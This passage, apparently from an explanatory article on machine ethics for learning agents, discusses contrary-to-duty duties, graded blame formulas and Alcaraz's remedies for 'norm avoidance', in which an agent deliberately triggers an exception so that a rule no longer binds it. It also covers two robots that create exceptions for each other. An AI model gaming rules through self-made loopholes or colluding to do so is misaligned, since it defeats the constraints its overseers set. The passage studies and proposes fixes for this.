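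The m terms cancel over a whole run, so without discounting the expected charges add up to the expected moral cost minus the value of m at the start. This leaves the ranking of policies by wrongfulness unchanged. But the courier now incurs the charge when it turns onto the road, where Hammerton would locate the wrong, and even a per-action penalty based on this charge would keep it off the road. The charge also counts the wrong only once, whereas the simpler remedy of labelling both the road and the crossing counts it twice. However, someone has to estimate m, which takes as much knowledge of consequences as estimating a long-run moral cost.

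A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only once an agent has broken another duty. In Roderick Chisholm's classic example (1963), a man ought to go and help his neighbours, but if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Suppose a courier must not block a garage, but must leave a phone number if it does. It can park elsewhere, block the garage and leave the number, or block the garage and leave nothing.

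Neufeld explains that the Pac-Man method would punish the last two options equally. The agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to park elsewhere implies a prohibition on everything else. The rule about the phone number then has no effect on the penalties, and a courier that is going to block the garage anyway has no reason to leave its number. Neufeld suggests graded penalties for such cases, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle them without further help from the supervisor. If the penalty were 1 for blocking the garage with a number and 1.5 without one, the courier would have a reason to leave the number and a stronger reason to park elsewhere. The lower penalty must stay above zero, or the courier could block the garage without penalty by leaving its number.

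Responsibility can also come in degrees. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how blameworthy an action a is for an outcome by comparing it with each alternative a′:

blame = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)) × [N − max(0, cost(a′) − cost(a))] / N

The agent's degree of blame is the highest result for any alternative. The first factor is how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative would have. The second reduces the blame if the alternative would have been worse for the agent, and a larger N makes this reduction smaller. With a suitable N, someone who could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life gets very little blame for the stranger's death.

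At the courier's crossing, a grave wrong happens whatever the robot does, so its blame for the choice it makes there is 0. When it turned onto the road, it raised the probability of a grave wrong from 0 to 1. Suppose N is 12 and the cost of an alternative is the task return it would have given up. Trespassing would have given up 1 point and waiting 6, so the two comparisons give 11/12 and 6/12, and the robot's blame is the larger value, 0.92. The designer still has to choose N, and if N is low, the robot is excused whenever doing right would have greatly reduced its task return.

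### Making a rule stop applying

An agent can gain by bringing about an emergency or exception that excuses a wrong. The taxi that delayed its passenger until evening so that it could drive fast did this, and Alcaraz says people do it too. Dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because people wanted to get around the restrictions on going out. Alcaraz doubts that a law against this would be fair, since it would probably apply to genuine dog lovers too. But Alcaraz holds that artificial agents have no rights to protect, so a designer can expect ideal behaviour from them, not just permissible behaviour.

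In Alcaraz's terms, something defeats a norm by making an exception apply, as a blocked road may defeat a ban on driving on the pavement. An agent that does what a norm forbids always fails to comply with it, but it violates the norm only if no exception applies. A count of violations therefore leaves out any wrong for which the agent first created an exception.

Alcaraz allows non-compliance with a defeated norm in two situations. In one, something outside the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. In the other, the agent defeated the norm while following a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force. Anything else is norm avoidance. (The formal definition literally requires both conditions at once, but the worked examples treat either as enough.)

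To apply this definition, a program has to determine who was responsible for the defeat. The agent learns a value Q_D(s, a, n) for each action and norm n, which is 0 if the norm will stay in force and −1 if its defeat is certain. Alcaraz holds the agent responsible if it takes action a when some other available action x satisfies

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

The agent could have made the defeat less likely. Q_D keeps the worst value along a path instead of adding values up. A norm may stay defeated for many steps, so a sum would make the agent seem more responsible merely for taking a longer route afterwards. Once the agent is responsible for the defeat, the program records this and counts later non-compliance with that norm against the agent.

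Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each based on a strict ranking of aims. An agent using Lex first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms it defeated itself, and then maximises reward. An agent using Lex-C follows the same order, but just before maximising reward it tries to reach as many goals as possible and then to comply even with norms that something else defeated. Lex-O keeps the Lex-C order but excuses an agent that defeated a norm on the best route to another goal, provided that the route involved no violation or norm avoidance. The table gives the results for Alcaraz's six test cases.

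| Situation | Correct course, according to Alcaraz | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked road lifts the ban on driving on the pavement; no detour | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a detour | Take the detour | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent may buy extra electricity only if it draws too little from a shared pool | Draw the normal amount and buy none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
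| The same, but drawing less lets the agent share with its neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only when it is late | Leave on time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but waiting lets the tram pick up more passengers at a busy stop | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that only maximised reward did the right thing only in the first case. Lex fails in the second because the agent didn't block the road, so only reward separates the pavement from the detour. In the fourth, Lex and Lex-C refuse to buy electricity because the agent's own generosity lifted the restriction. Alcaraz suggests that anyone who disagrees with the verdict there could use Lex-C instead. All six cases are tiny, involve no chance and come from the same definition of norm avoidance as the remedies. They confirm that the rankings work as intended,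 but reveal little about how an agent would behave with imperfect estimates.

Errors could matter a lot, because any difference in Q_D, however small, makes the agent responsible. Suppose the courier has an 11% chance of being late if it leaves by the north gate and a 10% chance if it leaves by the south gate. If it takes the north gate and is late, then under Alcaraz's measure it is fully responsible for any exception that follows, while under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure its blame is at most 0.01.

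A designer who adds up moral penalties could use that graded measure to penalize avoidance. Suppose the courier robot may cross yards when it is late, and it dawdles, raising its chance of being late from 0.1 to 0.9. If dawdling and leaving promptly are equally burdensome for the robot, its degree of blame for being late is 0.8. Crossing the yard could then carry a moral penalty of 0.8 instead of 0, so the robot would gain little by dawdling.

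The courier that waits for permission is harder to classify, because its own action also makes a ban stop applying. If the designer writes the norm as "do not enter private yards", with an exception for permission, the courier defeats the norm by asking the owner. Lex would then rank crossing with permission below not crossing at all. This problem does not arise if the norm forbids only entering without consent, because crossing with permission then complies with it. Unlike dawdling, getting consent removes the owner's complaint, but Q_D does not represent this difference. Alcaraz acknowledges that telling a duty from its exceptions probably requires more expert knowledge than these methods use.

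Two agents can also create exceptions for each other. If one courier robot parks across a road, another can drive on the pavement without being responsible for the blockage, and they can swap roles the next day. Alcaraz leaves such collaboration as an open problem. A designer who runs both robots could treat them as one agent and count an exception created by either against both, but this would not work for robots that belong to rival companies.
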